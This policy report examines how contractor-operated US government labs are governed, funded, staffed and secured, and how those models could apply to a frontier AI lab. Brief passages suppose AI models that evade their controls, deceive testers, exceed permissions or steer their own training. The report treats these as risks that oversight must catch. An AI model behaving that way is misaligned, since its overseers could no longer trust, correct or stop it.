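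Aerospace's enabling clauses are a good model for access. An agency could require every developer that sells to it to provide its models for testing, answer technical questions and explain known failures. The clauses worked in the missile programme because every builder had an Air Force contract. A developer with no federal contracts would have no such obligation unless Congress created one. If a test result meant that a company had to change or withdraw a model, the agency should order this in writing, as the Air Force did with its numbered directives, so that the nonprofit does not unintentionally become a regulator.

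Even with these rights, the nonprofit would depend on each developer to tell it which unreleased versions and training records existed, because it might not know which ones to ask for. Its staff would know the parent's systems far better than other developers' systems, so at first the nonprofit would probably test the parent's systems more thoroughly than its rivals', or trust the parent more.

The Air Force's advance to Aerospace shows that a sponsor can provide the start-up money. An AI tester would also have to pay for a lot of computing, and accepting it free from the parent would restore the dependence that the spin-out was meant to end. The 1984 policy letter helps with ownership because it requires a new FFRDC's assets, which can include intellectual property, to go to the government if the centre closes. The parent would therefore not get the secret tests back.

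A testing team that left an AI developer would find it hardest to stop depending on developers for knowledge. Aerospace's engineers kept their skills current by working on real missiles every day, while the testing team would know how its former company trained models in the year the team left. After that, it would have to learn from the companies it was testing. Doing some research of its own would help, which is a good reason to pay it the kind of allowance that Congress disliked at Aerospace. It should also recruit from several developers. If it drew three quarters of its staff from one company, as Aerospace did, it would probably keep looking for that company's kinds of failure.

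## Keeping control of the mission through the contract

Whatever kind of operator a sponsor chooses, it then has to keep that operator working on the sponsor's mission. American government labs generally follow the principle that the government decides what a lab will do and the operator decides how to do it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the Manhattan Project's sites, spelled this out in 1951. According to DOE (2025), in its guide to operating contracts, the commission likened its operators to the branch offices of an industrial company and listed four principles:

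- The operator accepted that the commission was legally responsible for the atomic energy programme.
- The commission accepted that the operator was an established organisation with proven technical and administrative ability.
- The commission would have full access to information about the work, and whatever power to control and supervise it the commission found necessary.
- The operator would use its own initiative and ingenuity as fully as the law allowed.

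The last two principles conflict, and the commission's power to supervise is the stronger one because the commission judges how much supervision is necessary. A sponsor that loses confidence in an operator can therefore start deciding how the work is done, as well as what the work is. Operators have still kept considerable freedom. In 1982 the Supreme Court described them as having "substantial autonomy" in their operations and purchasing, under the government's general direction.

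Leaving methods to the operator works best when they have little bearing on what the sponsor receives, but in AI they can affect it substantially. Using a model to write its successor's training code, for example, is a choice of method that could change how soon the successor arrives and how well anyone understands it. A sponsor that left every choice of method to the operator would give away some decisions it meant to keep.

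### The sponsor's tools

The operating contract or sponsoring agreement sets out the lab's purpose, usually in broad terms. DOE's contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory requires the University of California to manage the lab and carry out the missions and programmes DOE assigns. DOE then fills in the details with work authorizations, written instructions for particular work. DOE officials told GAO that this system lets them add or change requirements quickly, sometimes within weeks. Agencies also approve an FFRDC's research plan each year. At defence FFRDCs, according to the Congressional Research Service, the main sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract.

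DOE leaves some research to the operator by letting lab directors fund projects of their own choosing, which is meant to keep the labs scientifically strong and able to respond to new needs. DOE's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026) gives directors broad flexibility in running the programme that funds this work. An AI lab would benefit from the same freedom, but the sponsor should limit how much computing the director can use this way, so that the director could not start a major training run without asking the sponsor.

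Federal employees in an on-site field office supervise the operator day to day. The DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracting* describes the head of this office as the official point of contact between the department and the operator. At an AI lab, some of the office's staff would need to be able to interpret training records and test results themselves, or the office would have to rely on the operator to explain its own work.

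Sponsors also limit work for other customers. DOE's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) sets rules for work that DOE sites do for non-federal customers. At labs under DOE's Office of Science, outside work needs an in-depth review once it passes a 20% threshold tied to the lab's operating budget.

Congress limits defence FFRDCs in a different way, by capping the staff years that the Pentagon can use each year and divide among its centres. Supporters of the cap expect the shortage to make officials send the centres only work that needs them. Defence officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was much greater than the cap allowed, so they postponed some work to later years. The cap doesn't apply to work for other agencies. The Defense Business Board also found it unclear how rigorously the Pentagon divides up the staff years.

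A cap on staff time would restrain an AI lab even less, because a few researchers can direct an enormous amount of computing. Capping the computing available to each project would be more effective.

### What a rating is worth at Los Alamos

The sponsor's main financial tool is the award fee, the part of the operator's payment that depends on a yearly rating. Before the year begins, the sponsor issues a performance plan that sets goals and the money attached to each. NNSA (2024) put 35% of Triad's award fee for Los Alamos on nuclear weapons work in fiscal year 2025 and divided the rest among five other goals. The operator receives 91% to 100% of the money for a rating of "Excellent" and 76% to 90% for "Very Good".

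NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the results for the year that ended that September. Multiplying the money for each goal by the percentage Triad earned gives its fee:

| Goal | Fee available | Share earned | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9,960,423 | 90% | $8,964,381 |
| Global nuclear security | $2,845,836 | 93% | $2,646,627 |
| Science and technology | $2,845,836 | 98% | $2,788,919 |
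| Site operations, including safety and security | $4,268,754 | 85% | $3,628,441 |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4,268,754 | 75% | $3,201,566 |
| Leadership | $4,268,754 | 93% | $3,969,941 |
| Total | $28,458,357 | 88.55% | $25,199,875 |

NNSA rounded the total to 89%, a rating of "Very Good". Triad missed out on about $3.3 million, including $1.1 million for construction, where many high-priority projects were late and over budget. Under the plan, the dollar amounts are guidelines, and a federal official alone makes the final decision. A serious safety or security failure can also limit the ratings.

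The lost fee was less than 0.1% of Los Alamos's annual research and development spending, but it matters more to Triad than that comparison suggests, because the fee is what the operator earns on top of its repaid costs. Even so, the leadership score shows that an operator can lose little money for failures that weaken its sponsor's control. Under the leadership goal, NNSA complained that it could not consistently rely on Triad's system for checking its own work. Local federal officials had also heard late about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and unplanned releases that had to be reported to the state. NNSA still rated Triad's leadership "Excellent", and Triad lost only about $300,000 for all its shortcomings under that goal.

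Ratings also do little to help a sponsor see which operator to worry about. In Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, the seven operators with a listed percentage all earned between 89% and about 92%, though they may all have done well. The operator of the Savannah River Site did much worse on incentives tied to clearly defined milestones, earning about $13 million of a possible $32 million.

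An AI sponsor should therefore attach a good share of the fee to specific events, such as passing an unannounced test of the lab's shutdown procedure or reporting any serious incident within a day. Operators will concentrate on whatever the sponsor measures, so some of the fee should depend on the sponsor's general judgement. But late notice that a model had evaded its controls should reduce an operator's fee by far more than late notice of a drone reduced Triad's.

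### Drift and weak oversight

Mission creep is the gradual spread of a lab's work beyond its original purpose to new fields or customers. MITRE's search for new work after SAGE is an example. In 1995 a task force on the future of DOE's labs accepted that the labs could apply their skills to new problems, but warned them against entering areas that other researchers already served well.

An AI lab would be especially prone to mission creep because almost every agency can find a use for a capable model. A lab founded to test whether models can help design weapons could end up building office assistants for many other agencies. Each project might look reasonable on its own, but together they could take staff and computing away from the testing. A yearly review of all projects together would be more likely to catch this than case-by-case approval.

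Sponsors have often been poor at such supervision. GAO has kept DOE's contract management on its list of government activities at high risk of waste and mismanagement since 1990. It narrowed the entry in 2009 to major contracts and projects at NNSA and the office that cleans up nuclear sites. In 2025 it still wanted better workforce planning, project management and monitoring of construction costs. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, NNSA alone spends over $20 billion a year on nine operating contracts. The problems have lasted through so many administrations that they probably have more to do with the difficulty of supervising such contracts than with any particular official.

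The Congressional Research Service recounts other gaps that GAO found at the defence and homeland security departments. In 2022 GAO reported that the Pentagon office in charge of FFRDC policy did not have yearly access to information on how well the centres performed. Without it, the office could miss duplicated work or chances to move money to better uses. In 2024 GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's check for overlapping projects might miss some. The department also judged its centres partly on incomplete surveys of the officials who used their work, and did not analyse the officials' written comments thoroughly.

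These failures are undramatic, but similar ones could be serious in AI. If several agencies sponsored AI work at different centres, one might fund a capability that another had decided was too dangerous to develop. A central office would need to know about every large training run at a government-sponsored lab, including runs that another agency had approved.

### Micromanagement

Other reviewers have complained of too much supervision. In a 2013 joint report on the national laboratories, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation argued that a growing chain of DOE officials was approving and rechecking decisions that belonged to research teams and lab managers. In their view, hundreds of federal employees at the sites were regulating research "by proxy", which made routine business slower and more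 expensive.

A federal commission on the national laboratories made a similar case in 2015. It blamed a loss of trust between DOE and its labs, and wanted the department to set the direction, give the labs more freedom to follow it, and then hold them to a high standard of openness and accountability. The three think tanks added that when one lab failed, DOE should punish that lab or dismiss its operator instead of imposing new rules on all of them. This advice is sensible, but hard for an official to follow when Congress asks what the department has done to prevent another scandal.

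The complaints about lax and excessive supervision can both be true. A sponsor can inspect thousands of small decisions and still miss the large ones, because checking purchases and paperwork is easier than judging whether a complex project is in trouble. At an AI lab, requiring approval for every experiment would slow the work badly and overwhelm the field office with requests. The office would do better to require approval only for training runs above a set size, and to spend its time understanding those few runs.

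DOE is now trying to reduce the burden. In August 2026, it announced revised operating rules in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), citing more than three decades of outside recommendations. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 revised or cancelled directives, 34 of which were in the lab's contract. DOE says it is preserving strong safety and security protections, but it is too early to know whether the changes will save much time or weaken any useful checks.

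### Letting operators check themselves

Since 2002 DOE has looked for a middle way in contractor assurance systems. Under these systems, the operator inspects its own work, records problems, ranks them by risk, corrects them and tells the government about the important ones. The field office checks whether the system works and can inspect less often in areas where it does, although nuclear safety rules require some federal checks regardless.

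The approach makes sense because an operator's staff see far more of the work than federal inspectors can. Its weakness is that the operator decides what counts as a serious problem. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies, noted that some of the systems were more mature than others and told DOE to verify that the systems could catch problems early.

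Later reviews justified that caution. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) reports that in 2024 DOE inspectors examined a sample of about 4,000 problems at nine sites and found that contractors had handled a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of nuclear safety violations and shortcomings as suggestions, lessons learned or optional improvements, and so corrected them late or not at all.

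GAO examined three clean-up contracts. Federal offices at Hanford and Idaho had declared their contractors' systems effective without defining "effective" or setting criteria for it. The Hanford contractor found in its own review that it had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40% of sampled problems in the two most serious categories. The Los Alamos office did not reach a verdict on its clean-up contractor, a different company from Triad. That contractor's training programme had broken down in 2023, leading to a stop-work order and a 90-day delay.

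Three contracts cannot represent the whole department, and cleaning up waste differs from doing research. Still, NNSA's complaints about Triad show that a research lab can have the same problem. A small industry survey in March 2026 also found that contractors were more confident than their supervisors. Of the contractor employees who replied, 62% called their systems effective, while 67% of the DOE staff called them only "somewhat effective".

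Oversight of an AI lab would depend heavily on self-reporting, since the lab's staff would usually be the first to see a model deceive a tester or exceed its permissions. But they would be under pressure to finish the model and could be tempted to record a warning sign as a "lesson learned." The field office should have direct access to the original records and regularly reclassify a random sample of incidents. If it often rated incidents as more serious than the operator had, it should increase inspections and reduce the operator's fee.

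### Who would decide what at an AI lab

The table below extends current practice to six decisions about frontier AI. The GOCO column assumes that the government owns the computers and that the contract gives it the model. The FFRDC column assumes a centre like MITRE's, whose operator owns or rents its own facilities. The GOCO column also applies to labs that are both GOCOs and FFRDCs. The commercial column assumes that an agency pays to use a company's model.

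| Decision | GOCO contract | FFRDC agreement | Commercial contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | The sponsor authorises it and the operator designs it | The sponsor approves the project and the centre decides on runs within it | The company |
| Stop the run | Either the sponsor or the operator | The centre directly, or the sponsor by withdrawing approval or money | The company |
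| Let models do AI research | The operator, unless the contract reserves the decision for the sponsor | The centre, unless the agreement reserves the decision for the sponsor | The company |
| Release the model | The sponsor | Whoever holds the rights under the agreement | The company |
| Copy the weights | The sponsor, while the operator guards them | The centre holds them, and the agreement sets the sponsor's rights | The company, which usually sells access without handing over a copy |
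| Publish the research | The operator, after the sponsor's security review | The centre, after the sponsor's security review | The company |

Only the GOCO contract clearly gives the government a copy of the model and the power to start and stop training. The forecasting workshop required both of a government-led project. An FFRDC agreement could provide the same control, but the sponsor would have to negotiate for it.

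The right to stop a run is useful only if someone can exercise it in time. If a model starts behaving dangerously overnight, a work authorization that takes weeks to change is too slow. The contract should name a federal officer who can order an immediate stop and should also let the operator's senior staff stop a run. The operator should not lose any of its fee if the alarm proves false.

The default rule is least suitable for AI research done by models, because it would treat that research as a question of method and leave it to the operator. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 about models coming closer to improving themselves without human intervention. A sponsor could lose control of its mission if models began choosing experiments and changing the training process faster than the field office could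 follow. The sponsor should approve in advance how much computing power models may direct, which parts of the training process they may change, and which changes a person must review.

Decisions about publication also need to be made in advance. DOE's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires the department to make research results public in a timely manner, within legal, security and privacy limits. This is a good default for the science a lab does with AI. But a paper describing a better way to train models could help a rival nearly as much as stolen weights would, so researchers should know before they start a project whether they can publish the results.

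### What the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic left open

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to combat. Anthropic supported lawful national security work but ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits.

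The dispute became public in February 2026. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier AI company. The Act lets the government direct industrial production for national defence, and it was unclear how it would apply to terms of use. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military systems.

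By September Biddle was calling the result an "acrimonious breakup", and the Pentagon could use AI tools from its contracts with the other companies. But the break was incomplete. In June there were reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government still wanted the company's best model after punishing it, and the dispute had not produced a general rule on who may limit military uses of AI.

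A commercial contract also doesn't settle what the company's next model will do. jhallard imagines the government forcing a company to supply its current model without restrictions. Within months that model falls behind its competitors, and the company's next model refuses some military requests because the company has trained the refusals into its weights. The government demands a version without the refusals but can't describe precisely what the company should build. An agency could write better terms than the scenario assumes, but the scenario does show that access to one model gives a customer little control over its successors.

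Such a contract also does not settle who may release a model to the public. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review describes officials, cloud providers and AI companies improvising the decision, and concludes that it remains unclear who has the authority to make it. An executive order that June rejected licensing for new models and instead created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access 30 days before release.

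A GOCO contract would have settled most of these questions in the government's favour, but it could not have guaranteed that researchers would work willingly. jhallard expects that if the government forced researchers to remove safeguards, they would work more slowly and some of the most important would leave.

### When the operator cannot refuse

The control that would have prevented the dispute would also have removed Anthropic's power to object. If the sponsor of a GOCO lab ordered a model for mass surveillance of Americans and government lawyers had approved the order, an operator whose contract requires it to carry out any mission the government assigns would have little ground to refuse. The sponsor would own the model and could have someone else remove any refusals the operator had trained into it.

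There is a good case for giving the government the final word. Voters can elect and remove political leaders, but not the executives of a supplier that can veto military operations. But this argument depends on voters, courts and Congress knowing what the government is doing. They may not know what it does in a secret lab, and existing law may not clearly forbid a use that Congress did not foresee.

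The award fee makes it even harder for an operator to resist an improper order, because the agency that gave the order has discretion to reduce the fee. The sponsor can also replace the operator. Individual researchers could resign, but secrecy rules would limit what they could say about why.

Congress could reduce the danger by writing the most important limits into law, so that a sponsor could not waive them with a work authorization. The contract could also require consent from someone outside the sponsoring agency before anyone removes a model's safeguards or copies its weights to another agency. Chicago's right to approve DuPont's major technical decisions is a partial precedent, although it covered the design of the plant, not the use of the bomb.

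For other cases, the operator should be able to refuse a specific order, continue the rest of its work, and send the dispute to an inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress. An independent official would have to set the fee for the disputed work. An operator could abuse this right to bargain for better terms or to avoid work its staff disliked, so the contract should list the few kinds of orders the right covers. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over such a list after the models were in use, when neither side could easily back down.

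## Hiring and keeping staff

The difficulty of hiring staff is one of the oldest reasons for using a contractor to run a government lab. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the 1940s, as now, many people thought the federal government was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. Because the contractor employs the staff, it can skip civil service hiring procedures and negotiate salaries. For open research, it can also hire foreign citizens, whom federal agencies can rarely appoint.

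The operator of an AI lab would have to close a very large pay gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the pay cap that covers nearly all government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The cap is a little under $200,000, so new PhDs often receive roughly $400,000 a year and senior researchers roughly $1 million or more. The federation proposed a new AI FFRDC for the Commerce Department and argued that it could recruit from the same pools as industry. Contractor employment makes that possible for new PhDs, but much less so for senior researchers.

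### How much pay the government will repay

Congress limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. A 2013 law set the limit at $487,000 a year. It rises with an index of labour costs for all workers and reached $671,000 for 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). Aprio's *2025 and Estimated 2026 Compensation Limits* (2025) estimates a limit of about $695,000 for 2026.

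An operator could therefore pay a new PhD $400,000 and recover all of it. If it paid a senior researcher $1 million, it would have to cover about $305,000 itself, and a nonprofit operator's own money comes largely from its fee. The operator's share for a hundred such researchers would be about $30 million a year, more than Triad's entire $25.2 million fee for running Los Alamos in fiscal year 2025.

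Agencies may make narrow exceptions to the compensation limit for scientists, engineers and other specialists, according to the law firm bulletin Crowell & Moring's *Compensation Caps Rule Finalized* (2016). Before choosing an operator, an AI sponsor should decide whether it will grant these exceptions, because bidders can't plan their hiring otherwise.

Even pay below the limit must be reasonable and properly chargeable to the contract, according to the White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview*. An auditor used to ordinary engineering salaries might well question paying $400,000 to someone just out of graduate school. The sponsor and operator could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence of market pay.

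### What Anthropic pays

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give unusually good figures on staff costs at one frontier company. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that the average employee cost about $107,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.28 million a year. Stock accounted for $1.07 billion of the quarter's bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Excluding stock, the average is about $475,000 a year.

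These averages are not researchers' salaries, because they cover all of the company's 5,300 employees, including sales and administrative staff, and include benefits and payroll taxes. Stock still appears to be the main obstacle for an FFRDC, since the cash part of the average is well within what the government will reimburse.

A nonprofit operator has no shares to offer staff. A company running a GOCO lab could give staff shares, but the shares' value would depend on the company's commercial success, which might have little to do with the lab's work.

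Employees can make very large gains from stock. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made its employees' holdings worth about $232 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's holdings at roughly $44 million and reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. Recent recruits probably have far less than the average, and nobody joining now can count on similar growth.

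This wealth might help a public lab, because a researcher who has already made $20 million can afford to work for $400,000. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. So a sponsor might do well to approach them in 2027.

High pay doesn't always keep people either. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

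### A budget for 500 researchers

Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC, for the Defense Department. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the institute has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per employee. That amount has to cover buildings, equipment and all other expenses as well as pay.

The table applies four rates to a lab with 500 researchers. The second row assumes that 400 of them earn $400,000 and 100 earn $1 million.

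| Basis for the estimate | Cost per researcher | Cost of 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute, all spending per employee | $186,000 | $93 million |
| Market pay for 400 junior and 100 senior researchers | $520,000 | $260 million |
| Anthropic's average staff cost without stock | $475,000 | $238 million |
| Anthropic's average staff cost with stock | $1.28 million | $642 million |

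The comparison understates the gap, because only the first row includes overheads. A lab paying market rates would still need money for offices, administrators and engineers to run its computers.

Computing is a separate cost that depends on the lab's job. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a centre testing existing models would need millions of dollars of computing a year, and that building an industry-scale model from scratch would cost tens or hundreds of millions. A lab that had to keep up with the leading companies would spend far more. According to the investor data site Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times its staff costs. At the same spending per employee, a lab of 500 people would spend about $3.7 billion a year on computing.

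That figure is too high for a government lab, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. But even a quarter of the figure would exceed the largest staff bill in the table.

Pay would therefore be most of a testing lab's budget, and matching market salaries could nearly triple it. At a lab that trains frontier models, salaries would be a fairly small part of the budget, and saving money on them would make little sense if it left less capable people in charge of billions of dollars' worth of machines. Yet the government's limit on the salaries it reimburses is the same for both kinds of lab.

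### When the sponsor cuts the money

Contractor staff also have less job protection than they might expect at a government lab. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), an FFRDC run by the California Institute of Technology, announced in February 2024 that it would lay off about 530 people, or 8% of its permanent workforce. Physics World's *NASA’s Jet Propulsion Laboratory to lay off more than 500 employees* attributes the cut to uncertainty over NASA's budget for a financial year that had begun several months earlier.

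More cuts followed, including 550 jobs in October 2025. According to Physics World's *NASA's Jet Propulsion Lab lays off a further 10% of staff*, this round would leave the lab with about 4,500 employees, down nearly a third from about 6,500 at the start of 2024. Chemistry World's *Nasa's Jet Propulsion Lab and home of Mars rovers loses 10%* reported fears of a brain drain.

NASA's budget may not fully explain JPL's layoffs. The lab's director, Dave Gallagher, presented the October layoffs as part of a reorganisation that would create "a leaner infrastructure" and help the lab compete, according to Eos' *JPL Workforce Decimated*. Civil servants weren't secure either, since about 4,000 people had left NASA itself in the previous six months. MITRE laid off more than 400 people in Virginia in 2025 after the government cancelled some of its contracts.

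An AI lab would probably lose people sooner than JPL did. Its best researchers would have offers from companies at several times their pay. If the budget were late, they might leave before the operator laid anyone off, and the lab might be left with the people who had the fewest offers.

Congress could reduce this risk by funding salaries for several years at a time and letting the operator hold a reserve. A reserve of six months' pay would be $130 million for the lab in the table's second row. The sponsor could also keep salary funds separate from computing funds, so that a funding delay would postpone chip orders rather than paychecks.

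### Clearances and citizenship

Researchers who work with classified information need a security clearance. In 2024 and 2025, a top-secret clearance typically took about eight months, long enough for companies to release a new generation of models. Recent FFRDCs have also needed about 18 months from first announcement to launch, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the operator of a new centre could start the clearance process only after winning the contract, its first newly cleared researchers would start classified work more than two years after the announcement. An existing national lab, with cleared staff and secure buildings, could start much sooner.

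With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, so requiring one would exclude many of the best candidates. In counts of authors at leading AI conferences, most top researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees abroad. Some have since become citizens, so the ineligible share is smaller, but the counts don't measure citizenship.

FFRDC status doesn't itself require a lab to hire only citizens, and the national labs employ many foreigners on open research. But export rules can require a licence before a lab shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, even inside the United States. An AI lab might need such licences for some of its unclassified work.

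How many staff need clearances also depends heavily on the lab's job. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that much of the work of testing models for security risks needs no classified information, though checking whether a model could leak particular secrets might. A testing lab could have a small cleared team for such questions and recruit everyone else from anywhere, while a lab that trained models on classified data would have to clear most of its researchers. An operator that required clearances for every job to keep things simple would lose good people for no benefit, and would pay new recruits high salaries while they waited for clearance.

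### Why a researcher might accept less

The Federation of American Scientists proposes to make up for the pay gap with industry mainly by offering research freedom. Senior researchers in industry often have to follow their company's agenda and have few chances to do basic work they can publish. Many have looked for university jobs despite drastically lower pay. The federation expects an FFRDC that studies how frontier models work and how to secure them to attract similar researchers.

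The argument is plausible, and Los Alamos's staff valued their freedom to publish unclassified work under the University of California. But an FFRDC researcher usually has less freedom than a professor, because the sponsor approves the research plan and reviews papers before publication. The appeal would be strongest at a lab that develops and publishes new ways to test models. At a lab that trains models in secret, researchers would have to accept lower pay and tighter limits on publishing than they might find in industry.

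Access to unreleased models could be a stronger attraction. A researcher at an AI company can usually study that company's newest models but not its rivals'. A government testing lab could let the same person compare unreleased models from several companies, but the lab would need the companies' agreement or a law requiring them to cooperate. Without either, anyone who left a leading company for the lab would give up both higher pay and access to the best models.

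A public mission would also attract some people, although other employers offer one too. Fore notes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. The lab would therefore compete with at least one company for some of the people most likely to accept a government salary.

### How many people would the lab need?

A lab that could do the same research with fewer people could afford to pay each of them more. AI models now do enough work inside the leading companies to make this realistic. According to *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), Anthropic's filings show that the value of its own use of its Claude models, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value exceeded the month's staff costs, excluding stock, for the first time. Anthropic doesn't pay itself those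 prices, so the figures are a better measure of growth in use than of true cost.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

But Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). Heavy use of AI therefore hasn't yet let a frontier company stop recruiting. This doesn't prove that research teams need more people, because many of the new employees must be serving customers. In the filing, Anthropic argues that the density of talent matters more than the amount.

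A sponsor could take the same view and hire 50 exceptional people instead of 500 ordinary ones. At Anthropic's average cost, including stock, 50 people would cost $64 million a year, which is less than 500 people would cost at the Software Engineering Institute's rate. But under the estimated 2026 limit, the sponsor could reimburse only about $35 million of their pay unless it granted exceptions.

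The limit covers pay but not computing. An operator that couldn't recover a senior researcher's full salary could still charge the government for AI agents to do part of that researcher's work. This would push a lab towards using AI even for jobs that people did better. It would also make the lab more dependent on the companies that supply the models, which is a particular problem for a testing lab because a company's model might be helping to judge that company's next one. A testing lab should use models from several developers for such work and have enough researchers to repeat the most important tests themselves.

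Contractor employment also doesn't raise pay for the federal officials who oversee the lab. They remain on civil-service pay, capped at about half of what a new PhD can earn at an AI company, and they would have more experiments to understand as AI sped up the operator's work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests frequent staff exchanges between its proposed centre and the Commerce Department's own AI testers. These would help officials keep their knowledge current, but the sponsor would still need some experts who had no plans to work for the operator.

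## Securing a contractor-operated lab

A lab's most sought-after researchers are often the people best placed to take its secrets. Contractors have run America's nuclear weapons sites with this risk in mind since 1943, and federal investigators have documented their security failures in unusual detail. These findings are the best available guide to how well a GOCO lab could protect a frontier AI model.

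### The protections at a nuclear site

The operator of a nuclear weapons lab has protections that few companies could arrange for themselves. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, and passing it to a foreign power can bring life imprisonment. The government investigates each person who needs this information before granting a "Q" clearance. Even people with clearances should see only what their work requires, and the labs keep some intelligence material in special rooms with further limits on entry.

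How a lab protects an area depends on what the area holds. According to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), the most basic areas have locks, guards and no-trespassing signs, and staff may not keep anything classified there. The areas for plutonium have fences, intrusion sensors, vehicle barriers and armed guards. In 2007 Los Alamos had 111 vault-type rooms, about 60,000 classified parts and millions of classified documents. That year it spent about $188 million on a security program that employed more than 900 people.

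Counterintelligence officers warn staff about foreign spies and question scientists who have travelled abroad. DOE can fine an operator that breaks the department's rules on classified information.

### Wartime spies and the Wen Ho Lee case

At least four people at wartime Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who described the design of the plutonium bomb in detail. The spies all had permission to be at the lab, so fences and guards did not stop them.

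Vetting was the control that failed with Fuchs. He came with a British delegation, and the Army accepted Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, although British files contained a report that he was a communist. The two governments were responsible for that mistake, and the University of California had no say in it.

Keeping out foreigners would have been a poor remedy. The other known spies were born in the United States, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a panel of outside advisers to President Clinton, thought the bomb might never have been finished without immigrant scientists.

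The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, began with a Chinese document that a US intelligence agency obtained in 1995. It described seven American warheads, including the W-88. Investigators looked for a spy among the bomb designers at the weapons labs and came to suspect Lee. The advisory board thought this search was too narrow. Important information about the W-88 had been available across the government and military since at least 1983, and investigators looked into only one of the seven warheads.

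In 1999, investigators found that Lee had moved nuclear weapons codes from classified computers to an unclassified system and onto unmarked portable media, though prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China. A DOE inspection of one weapons lab had warned in 1986 that a user could mark a classified file as unclassified without detection, then move it to the open part of the computer. Lee, the suspect in the W-88 inquiry, had signed waivers in 1995 that allowed monitoring of his work computers, but the FBI did not learn of them for years.

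The lab and the university were responsible for the computer system that let one employee do this, but the Justice Department and DOE were responsible for how Lee was then treated. He faced 59 counts and a possible life sentence, and spent nine months in jail awaiting trial. *Nuclear Scientist Set Free After Plea in Secrets Case* reports that an FBI agent admitted he had been wrong to testify that Lee lied to a colleague to get access to the colleague's computer.

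In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data, and the government dropped the other 58 (Northern Nevada Business Weekly, *Wen Ho Lee set free after pleading guilty*). The judge apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" of his detention (ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). At a Senate hearing, Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh insisted that he would have been convicted on every count at trial (The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer).

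AI labs can learn from both parts of this case. Weak computer controls let the files out, and the clumsy prosecution then made the labs less attractive to the people they needed. Some Asian American academics called on scientists to boycott the labs. A similar prosecution could badly hurt an AI lab that depends on foreign-born researchers.

### The 1999 report and the creation of NNSA

The advisory board, chaired by former senator Warren Rudman, interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five weapons sites. It concluded that DOE combined "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

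The board was impressed by the fences, guards and sensors, but found weaknesses in computer security, vetting, visitor controls and counterintelligence. It thought foreign agents probably couldn't shoot their way into a weapons lab but could apply for a pass, walk in and strike up a conversation. One lab had given Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who didn't need classified information. Elsewhere, officials had granted clearances just to shorten someone's walk from the car park.

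The board traced these problems to a lack of accountability. Until that year, Sandia had answered to nine DOE security organisations. When the board asked senior officials whom they reported to, they always answered, "It depends." A 1998 review had also found that, apart from cancelling a contract, DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish an operator for its day-to-day security.

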